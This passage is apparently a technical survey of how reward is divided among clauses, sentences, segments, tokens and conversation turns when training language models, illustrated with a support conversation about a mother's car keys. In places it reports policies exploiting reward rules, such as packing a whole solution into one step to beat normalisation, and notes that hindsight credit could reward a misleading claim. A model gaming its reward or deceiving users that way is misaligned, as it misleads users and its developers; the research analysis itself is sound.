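Small changes to the rule can also make the score depend again on how the reply is cut. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a reasoning step only if it makes the model more confident of the right answer than it was after any earlier step, so redundant steps earn nothing. If the reply about the keys earned credit only for exceeding its previous best score, it would get 6 points when cut into clauses or sentences but 4 as a single turn, because the finer cuts record the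 peak of 6 and the later drop is not subtracted.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about adding intermediate rewards to a task that already has a reward. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, developers add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is a score for each state (here, the text so far). The theorem guarantees that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

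The potential must be bounded and depend only on the state, and the added reward must use the same discount factor as the return. If $\gamma$ is 1, the episode must also be certain to end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises that the original theorem assumes a fixed potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a later result that allows the potential to change during training, but *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential updated along with the policy. The scores cancel only if a piece of text gets the same score when it ends one unit as when it begins the next. If a developer updates the judge between those two calculations, they may not cancel.

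In tasks that end, the final state also needs a potential of zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the rewards over an episode of $N$ steps:

$$G'=G+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every reply to the same message, so it can't affect which reply is best, but the final potential can. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The added reward makes the worse ending score higher for any discount factor above about 0.1. The term $\gamma^N$ also depends on the number of units, so a nonzero final potential can bring back the effect of the cut even though the rewards telescope.

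The scores for the reply about the keys meet the theorem's conditions if $\gamma$ is 1 and the task's own reward is the judge's score of 4 for the complete reply. With a final potential of zero, the last clause earns 4 − 3 = 1, as in the table, and the total is 4. The intermediate scores therefore don't change the objective, even if they are wrong. The objective still depends on the score for the complete reply, so a bad judgement of that reply would change what the policy should learn.

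Shaping can change how quickly the policy learns. With exact calculations, it would not change the advantage, because it subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$. In practice, an algorithm has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of replies, and a good potential gives it a better starting point. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for algorithms that learn $Q$ values, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates already include the potential.

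### What still depends on the cut

Telescoping rewards can speed up learning only if the algorithm gives different units different credit. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses GRPO with one reward for each response. The changes in score add up to the score of the finished response, so the researchers don't need to score unfinished text. In this setup, how the response is cut into units doesn't affect the objective or the speed of learning.

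When each unit is credited separately, errors in scoring unfinished text can matter. Suppose the judge reads "I can't help you get into her email without her permission" before the assistant has mentioned the insurer, and drops the score to 1 instead of 4. The refusal's reward becomes −4 instead of −1, and the next clause earns +5 instead of +2. The return from the refusal onwards is still −1, because these two errors cancel. But if each unit were credited only with its own change, as in Guo and colleagues' method, training would strongly discourage the refusal and strongly encourage the clause after it. Cutting at sentences would avoid the problem, because the judge would not score the text until both clauses were written.

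Random errors limit how small the units can usefully be. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the change between two scores has an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4, whatever the size of the unit. The clauses in the example truly change the score by 1 to 3 points, but most single tokens would change it by much less, so their rewards would be mostly noise. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports that token-level rewards worked less well than step-level rewards for agents acting over several turns, and suggests noise as a possible reason. If the whole turn shares one reward instead, the algorithm may need many replies to learn that the suggestion about the keys lowered the score.

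Small units can also leave the algorithm with little to learn from. Yue and colleagues found that the estimated chance of a correct answer stayed the same across many reasoning steps, so rewards based on changes in that estimate were mostly zero. They gave such steps a discounted share of the next significant change, if one came soon enough. This provides more feedback, but the same improvement can earn rewards at several steps, and the total may again depend on how the response is divided into steps.

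Normalisation can also undo the cancellation. Suppose two replies both end with a score of 4, one after four sentences and the other after eight. If the algorithm subtracts an average reward of 0.5 from every sentence, their totals become 2 and 0, which favours the shorter reply. If the average were −0.5, the totals would be 6 and 8, which favours the longer one. Subtracting a group average once from each reply's total would leave them tied.

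Two of the mathematics studies encountered this problem. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward of $1/K$ for each correct step in a solution of $K$ steps, and then subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ across all the sampled solutions. A fully correct solution therefore received

$$\frac{1-K\mu}{\sigma}$$

from its first step onwards. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the numerator is 0.9 for one step, 0 for ten and −1 for twenty. The policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average reward for every step, and avoided it by calculating the average over a fixed maximum number of tokens. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds a reward in the form of a potential difference but normalises it with GRPO. Its authors therefore treat the shaping theorem as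 an argument for the design, and not as a guarantee about the complete training method.

GRPO can give some steps too much weight even when nobody has divided the text into steps. In Sullivan and Koller's toy example, the output JKLNQU earns a high reward, but two weaker outputs also begin with JKL. The three outputs' average reward is below the group's average, so GRPO makes their shared opening less likely, which can make the good output less likely too. The opening also has a larger effect on the update because it occurs in three outputs. Correcting for how many outputs share each step improved results on reasoning tasks. The same problem could arise in emotional support if several weak replies and one good reply all began with a stock opening such as "This is hard to face."

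## Rewards inside a single reply: sentences, clauses, segments and tokens

A developer who wants to reward parts of a reply has to decide where the scores come from and which tokens receive them. A person or a classifier can judge each part. A reward model can learn scores for the parts from preferences between whole replies. Or a program can divide one score for the whole reply among its parts.

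Most of the experiments use an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the return from every point in the text. It takes a reward $r_t$ for each token, which can be zero for most of them, and estimates the advantage of token $t$ as

$$A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\big(r_{t'}+\gamma V(s_{t'+1})-V(s_{t'})\big)$$

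The expression in the large brackets is the surprise at token $t'$, or how much better the outcome looks after that token than the value model predicted. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes distant surprises count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and a reply of 48 tokens has a single reward at the end. The first token then receives only about 9 per cent of the final surprise ($0.95^{47}$), and the rest of its credit depends on the value model. A reward at the end of the token's own sentence would reach it more directly. Moving a reward can therefore change what a model learns in limited training, even when the total reward stays the same.

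### Toxicity in short continuations

Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023, as part of a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards, the beginnings of sentences that tend to draw out toxic text, and let it write up to 48 tokens. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the result from 0 to 1. In the baseline, each output received one reward, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. In the fine-grained version, sentence $j$ received

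$$r_j=T(y_{1:j-1})-T(y_{1:j})$$

where $T(y_{1:j})$ is the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences together. A sentence that raised the toxicity from 0.1 to 0.4 would receive −0.3.

These rewards telescope, so without discounting both versions rank any two outputs in the same order. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the unit of reward than most later ones.

Wu and colleagues sampled four outputs for each prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores over the prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity faster and kept the text more fluent, with a perplexity of 9.77 against 11.75 for one reward per output. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent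 writing.

However, the two versions were tuned differently. Wu and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both and chose ones that gave similar perplexity. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was three times as heavy for whole outputs (0.3) as for sentences (0.1), and $\lambda$ was 0.99 for whole outputs and 0.95 for sentences. They also found that a heavier penalty left more toxicity in the text. Some of the gap between 0.130 and 0.081 may therefore come from the lighter penalty, although the sentence version stayed fluent despite it.

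Toxicity is a value judgement, but a narrow one. Hostile language often sits in a few words, so scoring each sentence can locate it, and 48 tokens leave room for only two or three sentences. Perspective would probably give a low toxicity score to a long, polite reply that pressed the daughter to override her mother.

### Three kinds of error in one answer

In a second experiment, on factual questions, Wu and colleagues used three reward models. Each sub-sentence received +1 or −1 for relevance, each sentence +1 or −1 for accuracy, and the whole answer a score for completeness. During PPO training, each reward applied at the final token of its unit, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Workers compared the resulting policy's answers with those of a policy trained on whole-answer preferences. They preferred the first policy's answers in 30.5 per cent of cases and the second's in 24.5 per cent,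 and called the rest ties.

This comparison changed both the question and the unit. The reward model for overall preference picked the better of two answers 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.9 per cent for the completeness model. Both scored whole answers, so the completeness model's advantage can't come from a smaller unit. A developer might likewise improve a reward model for advice by asking whether the whole reply respects the mother's wishes, instead of asking which reply is better.

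The weights mattered too. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers grew about 76 per cent longer and copied large parts of the source passages. The remaining sentence rewards were mostly positive, so longer answers tended to earn a higher total.

### Learning segment scores from whole-reply preferences

Few developers have labels for every part of a reply, and Yin and colleagues designed their method to work without any. Their reward model gives each entropy segment $a_k$ a score $r(s_k,a_k)$, where $s_k$ is the prompt and the text before the segment. The score of a whole reply with $n$ segments is the mean, and training applies the standard recipe's preference formula to the means of a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$:

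$$e(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(s_k,a_k),\qquad L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(e(x,y^+)-e(x,y^-))}}$$

If the preferred reply has a mean segment score of 0.8 and the other has a mean of 0.3, the model assigns a probability of 62 per cent to the human choice, and the loss is 0.47. Training reduces the loss by raising segment scores in preferred replies and lowering them in rejected ones.

The reward model's training data doesn't label which segment made a reply better. The model has to learn this from about 700,000 comparisons, in which some kinds of phrase turn up in preferred replies more often than others. If preferred replies about dementia usually opened with sympathy and also gave better advice, the model could credit either the sympathy or the advice. It could fit the preferences equally well either way, but a policy trained on its rewards would learn to do different things depending on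 which it credited.

The scores also depend on where a segment comes in the reply. Yin and colleagues noticed that openings such as greetings tend to score low because they carry little information. PPO implementations usually subtract an average from the rewards and divide by their standard deviation. With one average for all segments, nearly every greeting would receive a strongly negative reward, and the authors warn that this would produce an "impolite LM". They therefore estimate a separate mean and standard deviation for each position $p=k/n$, using 60,000 examples from the preference data:

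$$\text{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\ln p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\ln p+b_\sigma,\qquad r_k'=\frac{r_k-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}$$

Suppose a reply opens with "This is hard to face", which scores 0.2, and opening segments average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sentence's normalised reward is +1. If all segments were used instead, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be −1. The choice of which segments to normalise against can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages sympathy at the start of a reply.

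After normalising, the program divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and passes the results to PPO.

### What happened when the unit changed

Yin and colleagues trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for four different units of text. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares replies to 805 general instructions with a reference model's replies. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long replies. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder requests, and its win rates below don't correct for length.

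| Unit of reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole reply | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| "Sentence", also cut at commas, colons and semicolons | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Entropy segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% |

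Entropy segments came first on every measure of quality, but the order of the other units depends on the measure. The "sentences", which are closer to clauses, beat whole replies on the raw win rate and on Arena-Hard. They also made replies 21 per cent longer, as expected when rewards are summed over many small units, and their lead disappears after correcting for length. If each comparison is a simple win or loss, a win rate of about 27 per cent on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The length-controlled figures for whole replies, "sentences" and tokens are therefore too close to rank. The four-point lead for entropy segments is harder to attribute to chance.

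Entropy segments also had the highest length-controlled win rates on two other models. With Phi3.1-mini, the rates were 19.39 for whole replies, 22.48 for tokens and 26.19 for entropy segments. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they were 21.20, 23.84 and 25.11, so the segments' lead over tokens was 1.27 points, down from 3.71. Yin and colleagues tried the clause-like unit only on Phi3-mini.

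Size alone can't easily explain these results, since entropy segments and clauses may be similar in length, yet their win rates differ by 5.5 points. Yin and colleagues attribute the advantage to segments that form complete units of meaning. In one example, an answer about earthquakes repeats its last sentence several times. The segment model gave the repetitions low rewards, while the token model still gave high rewards to some of their tokens. Lowering the entropy cutoff to 1.5, which makes segments shorter, also produced a weaker policy than cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25.

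The best unit may also depend on the task. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the policy trained with token rewards scored 87.3, compared with 86.7 for entropy segments, 84.1 for clauses and 77.8 for whole replies.

### Effects of the reward model, the normaliser and the split

Each unit of reward in that table had its own reward model, so both the unit and the model changed between rows. Yin and colleagues therefore also swapped the reward models, which lets us look at the two changes separately. The figures are length-controlled win rates for Phi3-mini.

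| Reward model | One reward per reply | One reward per entropy segment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to score whole replies | 27.05% | 14.39% |
| Trained to score segments | 27.15% | 31.05% |

With the segment model, rewarding each segment worked better than giving one reward at the end. This is the best evidence in the paper that the unit of reward matters. The comparison is imperfect because the single reward was the mean of the segment scores, while the separate rewards were normalised and then summed, so the policy was trained on a slightly different objective.

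When the whole-reply model, which had learned to score only finished replies, was used to reward each segment, the win rate fell below the 18.89 per cent measured before training, and the average reply shrank to 691 characters. If the reward model gave unfinished text low scores, each further segment would have reduced the policy's reward, which would explain why the replies became so short. A judge that works well on complete support replies may likewise score their clauses poorly, such as a refusal just before an offer of help.

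The normaliser had an even larger effect than the choice between whole replies and segments. Yin and colleagues kept the entropy segments and tried three simpler procedures. The length-controlled win rate was 19.64 with no normalisation, 17.34 with one average for all segments, and 20.30 with an average taken from final segments only. All three are well below the 27.05 for whole replies, so a team that used a single average would have concluded that segment rewards do harm. All three procedures also produced longer replies, of 2,420 to 2,551 characters.

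Dividing the reward among a segment's tokens mattered too. When Yin and colleagues put each segment's entire reward on one token, the win rate was 25.98 and replies averaged 2,666 characters. This leaves a reply's total reward unchanged, so the difference from the even split's 31.05 must come from how PPO learned, or from chance. When they repeated the full reward on every token, which multiplies a segment's reward by its length, the win rate was 26.34 and replies averaged 1,795 characters. The ranking depends on the test, since on Arena-Hard leaving the reward undivided had a higher win rate than the even split (39.1 per cent against 34.0), though with longer replies.

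Yin and colleagues trained the other units with standard recipes, which they tuned to keep the comparison fair. Clauses might still have done better if someone had put as much effort into a normaliser and a split for them.

### Weighted changes between sentences

A reward model can also score a sentence by the change it makes, as Wu and colleagues did for toxicity. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, but learned the scores from preferences between whole replies. They split replies with a trained model instead of punctuation rules, so their units are closer to ordinary sentences than those of Yin and colleagues.

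If every sentence counted equally, these changes would telescope, and training would produce an ordinary whole-reply reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each change by a weight:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\Phi(s_i)-\Phi(s_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $\Phi(s_i)$ is the score after sentence $i$. The model learns to calculate the weights by comparing the text up to each sentence with the finished reply. It is meant to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the finished reply.

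In the earlier example, the four sentences of the reply about the keys changed the judge's score by +2, +3, +1 and −2. With weights of 0.25 each, the weighted total is 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, it is 0, because the suggestion to hide the keys counts for more. The weights determine how far early sympathy can make up for bad advice at the end. Unequal weights also prevent the intermediate scores from cancelling, so a mistaken score for unfinished text can change which reply scores higher.

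This model was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a whole-reply model on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two replies. The largest gain, more than four points, was in reasoning. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and compared it on AlpacaEval with policies trained in other ways.

| Opponent's training | Raw win rate of the sentence-trained policy | Length-controlled win rate |
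|---|---|---|
| Whole-reply model, one reward per reply | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token model, a reward per token | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence model, one reward per reply | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Whole-reply model, a reward per sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

After the correction for length, sentence rewards were hardly better than the usual method, since an even contest would give 50 per cent. The comparison that changes only how the sentence model's rewards reach the policy gave 53.4 per cent, a small lead in the same direction as Yin and colleagues' result. Qiu and colleagues used a single random seed, so it is hard to tell how much either figure would vary between runs.

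The last row of the table is another version of the mismatch test. The rewards were changes in a whole-reply model's score, so errors in scoring unfinished text would cancel if each change counted equally, but the policy still did badly. Such errors can make each update noisier even if they don't alter the best policy, and the algorithm, Reinforce++, has no value model that could learn to predict and subtract them.

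Splitting replies into sentences was not enough on its own to improve on scoring whole replies. When Qiu and colleagues used the raw score after each sentence instead of the change in score, and took a plain average, the sentence model scored 40.1 per cent in their comparison and the whole-reply model scored 44.0 per cent. A version without a special marker at the end of each sentence won 46.0 per cent of its comparisons with the version that had one, but controlling for length removed the difference.

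In one of the paper's examples, which comes close to a value-laden conversation, a student is struggling with college courses and thinking of dropping out. The reply suggests identifying the difficult courses and meeting an adviser, and remarks that school often feels dull and frustrating. The reward model gives the suggestions high scores and the remark a low one. Qiu and colleagues approve of these scores because they see the remark as an unconstructive complaint. A counsellor might see it as a clumsy attempt at sympathy and prefer it to a third suggestion.

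### Sharing out a fixed score

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether smaller units are better. They argue that preferences are noisy and concern whole replies, so dividing them very finely can amplify the noise. Their method keeps an ordinary reward model and divides its single score first among the sentences, then among the tokens of each sentence.

To estimate how much a sentence matters, a program deletes one word from it, such as a noun or verb, and rescores the whole reply. It tries up to three deletions per sentence. In the last sentence of the reply about the keys, it might delete "hide", "keys" or "doctor". For each sentence $i$, it then fits a vector $v_i$ that relates changes in the sentence's numerical representation to changes in the score.

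The program divides the reward with a rule based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how several parties might share a joint gain. It looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i=\sum_j (v_i\cdot v_j)\,\beta_j,\qquad \beta_i u_i=1,\qquad R_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R$$

where $R$ is the reply's score and $R_i$ is the share of sentence $i$. In the simplest case, the vectors are all at right angles to one another, and $u_i$ is then just the length of $v_i$. If the four sentences had vectors of length 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the reply scored 4, their shares would be 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.

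A small network then gives each token a positive share of its sentence's reward. For the policy update, Chen and colleagues turn the shares into multipliers on the advantage $A$ of the whole reply:

$$A_t=A\left[(1-\eta)+\eta\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the reply, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\eta$ sets how much the shares matter. The clip keeps very large or small ratios within limits.

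All the shares are positive, which is a serious limitation when a reply mixes good and bad advice. As with a single score, training makes every sentence of a successful reply more likely, including the suggestion to hide the keys tonight. That suggestion might even receive the largest share, because in the simple case above a sentence's share depends on how much it changes the score, whether up or down. The separate labels used by Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because they can reward the sympathy and penalise the suggestion in the same reply.

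Chen and colleagues describe several related methods. Attention-based credit (ABC) divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which reflect how strongly the model draws on each token. SCAR uses Shapley values, another idea from cooperative game theory, to credit each token with its average contribution to the score across different combinations of tokens. MA-RLHF groups tokens into larger "macro actions" by fixed rules, so it changes the unit of action as well as the way credit is assigned.

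### Sentences, tokens or both

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They compared the full method with standard training and with versions that used only one of the two divisions. The sentence-only version spreads each sentence's share evenly over its tokens, and the token-only version gives every sentence an equal share. Both GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model judged the replies. The table shows how often the full method won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

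| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini: won / lost | Reward model: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per reply | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token shares only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |

The full method won more often than it lost in every row. Of the simpler versions, the token-only one came closest to it when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the sentence-only one came closest when the reward model was. These figures give no clear reason to prefer sentences to tokens.

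The bargaining added little. In a separate test against standard training, the full method won 53.3 per cent of comparisons and lost 38.3, while a version that gave all sentences equal shares won 51.4 per cent and lost 38.8. Estimating each sentence's influence was also the main source of extra computation. A training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for standard training.

Chen and colleagues argue for sentence-level rewards mainly because they make training steadier early on. They ran the first 500 updates at three learning rates (which set the size of each update), all higher than in the main experiment. The token-only version drifted from the starting model faster than the others, and its rewards varied more. In one run at the highest rate, the reward was below zero for a substantial part of training with ABC and SCAR, but not with the full method.

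The measurements at the normal learning rate are less conclusive. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed between checkpoints by an average of 0.0113 with one reward per reply, 0.0062 with token shares, 0.0013 with sentence shares and 0.0010 with both. The reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the differences between these averages. By steps 5,000 to 6,000, the averages were closer together, between 0.007 and 0.011. The token-only version also ended with a higher reward than the sentence-only version, although it had drifted further.

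If dividing a reply into smaller pieces amplifies noise, the problem could be worse for personal advice, where people often disagree about which reply is better. Chen and colleagues did not vary the amount of disagreement in the preferences, so their experiments don't test this.

### General instructions and judgements of value

Most of these results concern general instruction following. Yin and colleagues included preferences about harmlessness in the data for their reward model, but trained and tested the policy on general prompts. Qiu and colleagues trained their policy on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but tested it on AlpacaEval, where a typical request is for unusual Christmas traditions or a piece of code. A higher win rate there could come from better facts or clearer explanations rather than more considerate replies.

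The toxicity experiment and S2T-RLHF bear more directly on values. Chen and colleagues also tested their trained policies on four other datasets about safety and toxicity. On SafeRLHF, which includes refusals, the full method won 53.5 per cent of comparisons against standard training and lost 45.3 per cent. It also won more often than it lost on the other three datasets, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The results were mixed against methods that divide the reward among tokens. The full method lost more often than it won against SCAR on a set of adversarial requests, and against ABC on both toxicity datasets.

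The judge in these tests was a larger reward model from the same family as the one used in training. The reply it scored higher won, and it did not separately measure whether a reply was less toxic or refused more considerately. Chen and colleagues also didn't run the sentence-only and token-only versions on these datasets, so the results can't show which unit is better for judgements about safety.

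## Rewards for turns and runs of turns

Suppose the assistant answers the daughter's question about the keys by asking whether she has talked to her mother about giving up driving. She says she has been putting it off, and she sounds more upset than before. Four replies later, she decides to raise it at the weekend. A judge who read only the first exchange might give the assistant's question a low score, while a judge who read the whole conversation might think it was the most useful thing the assistant wrote.

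Conversations also make replies hard to compare. Each reply that GRPO samples gets a different answer from the user, so the samples have diverged by the second turn. To compare replies to the same conversation history throughout, developers would have to branch at every turn. Four replies at each of ten turns would produce more than a million conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to work out what each turn contributed with less compute.

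### Sharing out the score of a finished conversation

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had an AI judge read each conversation to the end before crediting any part of it. They used SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals and then negotiate, persuade or collaborate. GPT-4o scores how far a character reached its goal, from 0 to 10. The judge then rates each utterance (here, one turn) from 0 to 1 for its contribution, and the utterance's reward is

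$$r_t=\alpha_t\,G$$

where $G$ is the goal score and $\alpha_t$ is the rating.

A reward model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to and including the utterance. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter model that was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations and then trained on single turns. It writes several utterances for the same point in a conversation, the reward model scores them, and GRPO compares the scores. This avoids the branching problem because every candidate follows the same history, but the method doesn't simulate how the conversation would continue after each candidate.

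The researchers compared four ways of allocating credit. The table's middle column shows the credit each might give the four utterances of a conversation with a goal score of 8. The last column shows the trained policy's average goal score on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios.

| Allocation | Example rewards | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets the full score | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 |
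| One utterance gets the full score | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 |
| Proportional: shares add up to the full score | 3.2, 1.6, 3.2, 0 | 6.74 |
| Independent: each utterance has its own rating | 8, 4, 8, 0 | 7.21 |

The policy scored 6.76 before this training, so only independent ratings improved on it, and uniform credit made it much worse.

All four versions used the same unit. The policy chose one utterance at a time, and each utterance had its own reward, even when the rewards were equal. The spread of 1.6 points therefore comes from how the rewards were allocated, and the experiment can't show whether a turn is a better unit than a run of turns or a whole conversation.

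Proportional shares may have done worse because they depend on the length of the conversation. If the example had eight utterances of the same mixed quality instead of four, each share would be half as large. The reward model would then learn to give less credit to helpful remarks that tend to occur in long conversations.

The ranking also depends on how the reward model is used. In another test, Yu and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used each reward model to pick the best of several candidate utterances. Proportional shares now came first, with a goal score of 7.20, followed by one credited utterance (7.07), independent ratings (6.97) and uniform credit (6.79).

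### Labels made with hindsight

The full method averages an utterance's rewards for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. It raised the goal score to 7.81. When the judge instead labelled each utterance using only the conversation so far, the same training gave a goal score of 6.69, slightly below the starting score.

The reward model itself never sees the future in either version. Hindsight affects only the labels it learns from, and because training minimises the squared error, it learns roughly the average label for similar utterances in similar situations:

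$$R(s,a)\approx \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s,a\,]$$

Suppose the question about talking to her mother occurs in four recorded conversations, and a judge with hindsight gives it 8, 8, 6 and 2. The reward model learns to score it about 6. A live judge might give it 3 every time, because it leaves the daughter's own question unanswered.

Credit assigned in hindsight goes to whatever helped produce a good score. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help secure a better outcome in a negotiation. If the assistant falsely told the daughter that doctors always recommend hiding the keys, and she ended the conversation relieved, a judge who was asked only what had relieved her could credit the false claim.

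The choice of goals mattered about as much as the allocation. Doubling the weight of any one of the three rewards lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a fourth reward for staying in character lowered it to 6.30. Combining the three rewards also lowered the policy's score for keeping its character's secrets, from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set of scenarios, although none of the three had this effect alone.

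Several AI models gave utterances labels that correlated above 0.7 with one another, but this doesn't show whether people would agree with them. In a separate check, four people labelled the utterances in 20 conversations. Their labels had an average correlation of 0.82 with one another and 0.71 with GPT-4o's. However, two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even if one always scores two points lower than the other. The four people were also judging contributions to a character's goals, which may be easier to agree on than whether a remark was respectful.

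### Valuing a turn by its possible futures

A finished conversation shows only one way it could have gone, and a good question may fail just because the user is tired. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates an utterance's value from simulated continuations and uses Shapley values to divide the credit.

For a conversation with $n$ utterances by the agent, a program keeps some subset $S$ of them, together with the partner's responses to them, and deletes the rest. Two language models continue from there to the end, twice, and the average score of the endings is $v(S)$. The credit for utterance $i$ is the average difference it makes when added to the others, over every order in which they could be added:

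$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

In one of the paper's examples, three utterances can be added in six orders. The second utterance adds 1.2 in the two orders where it is added first, 0.8 or 1.0 where it is added second, and 0.6 in the two where it is added last, so its credit is the average, 0.9. Longer conversations have too many subsets to try, so the program samples up to 200 of them. Labelling one conversation can therefore take up to 400 simulated conversations.

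The method assumes that a conversation still makes sense with pieces missing. If the program deleted the assistant's refusal to help with the email and the daughter's angry response, a later apology for upsetting her would refer to nothing.

Rescaling causes a further problem because it always turns the lowest contribution into 0 and the highest into 10. In another example, a character called Mia wants to finish a video game while her friend wants help with a speech. Her four utterances contribute 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which the program rescales to 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Her last utterance scores 0 even though it helped a little. If all four replies in a support conversation had done harm, the least harmful would still score 10.

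Feng and colleagues tested simulated continuations and Shapley values separately on the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the partner. The goal score was 6.68 for Sotopia-RL, 6.89 with simulated continuations only, 6.96 with Shapley values only and 7.18 with both. But the 6.68 came from a version of Sotopia-RL that they had retrained with its published code. Yu and colleagues, who developed Sotopia-RL, had reported 7.17 with the same partner, and 7.39 in another table. Two runs of the same method can differ by about as much as the whole improvement, so SAVOIR's advantage is uncertain.

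Five expert annotators also compared how the two methods assigned credit in 14 scenarios. They found SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67.1 per cent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7 per cent. Fleiss' kappa across the human evaluation was 0.52. The annotators rated how strategic the agents' replies were, which is a strange standard for emotional support.

### Single turns, runs of turns and whole conversations

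*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) did vary the unit, applying Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to runs of turns. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. It makes the better reply more likely than it was under the starting model, and the worse one less likely.

The procedure begins with a SOTOPIA conversation in which the agent scored below 7 on its goal. GPT-4o picks out a turn that mattered and could have been better. The agent then replays the conversation five times from that turn, and the researchers keep the best version if it beats the original. GPT-4o chooses the run of turns that made it better, and a program takes an equally long run from the original. The training loss for each pair is

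$$L=-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w\mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w\mid h_t^w)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l\mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l\mid h_t^l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $y^w$ and $y^l$ are replies from the better and worse runs, $h$ is the conversation before each reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from it. With one turn in each run, this is ordinary DPO.

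The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged its scores for reaching goals and maintaining relationships over three conversation partners.

| Unit | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | | 5.16 |
| Single turn | DPO | 5.34 |
| Whole conversation | ETO | 5.45 |
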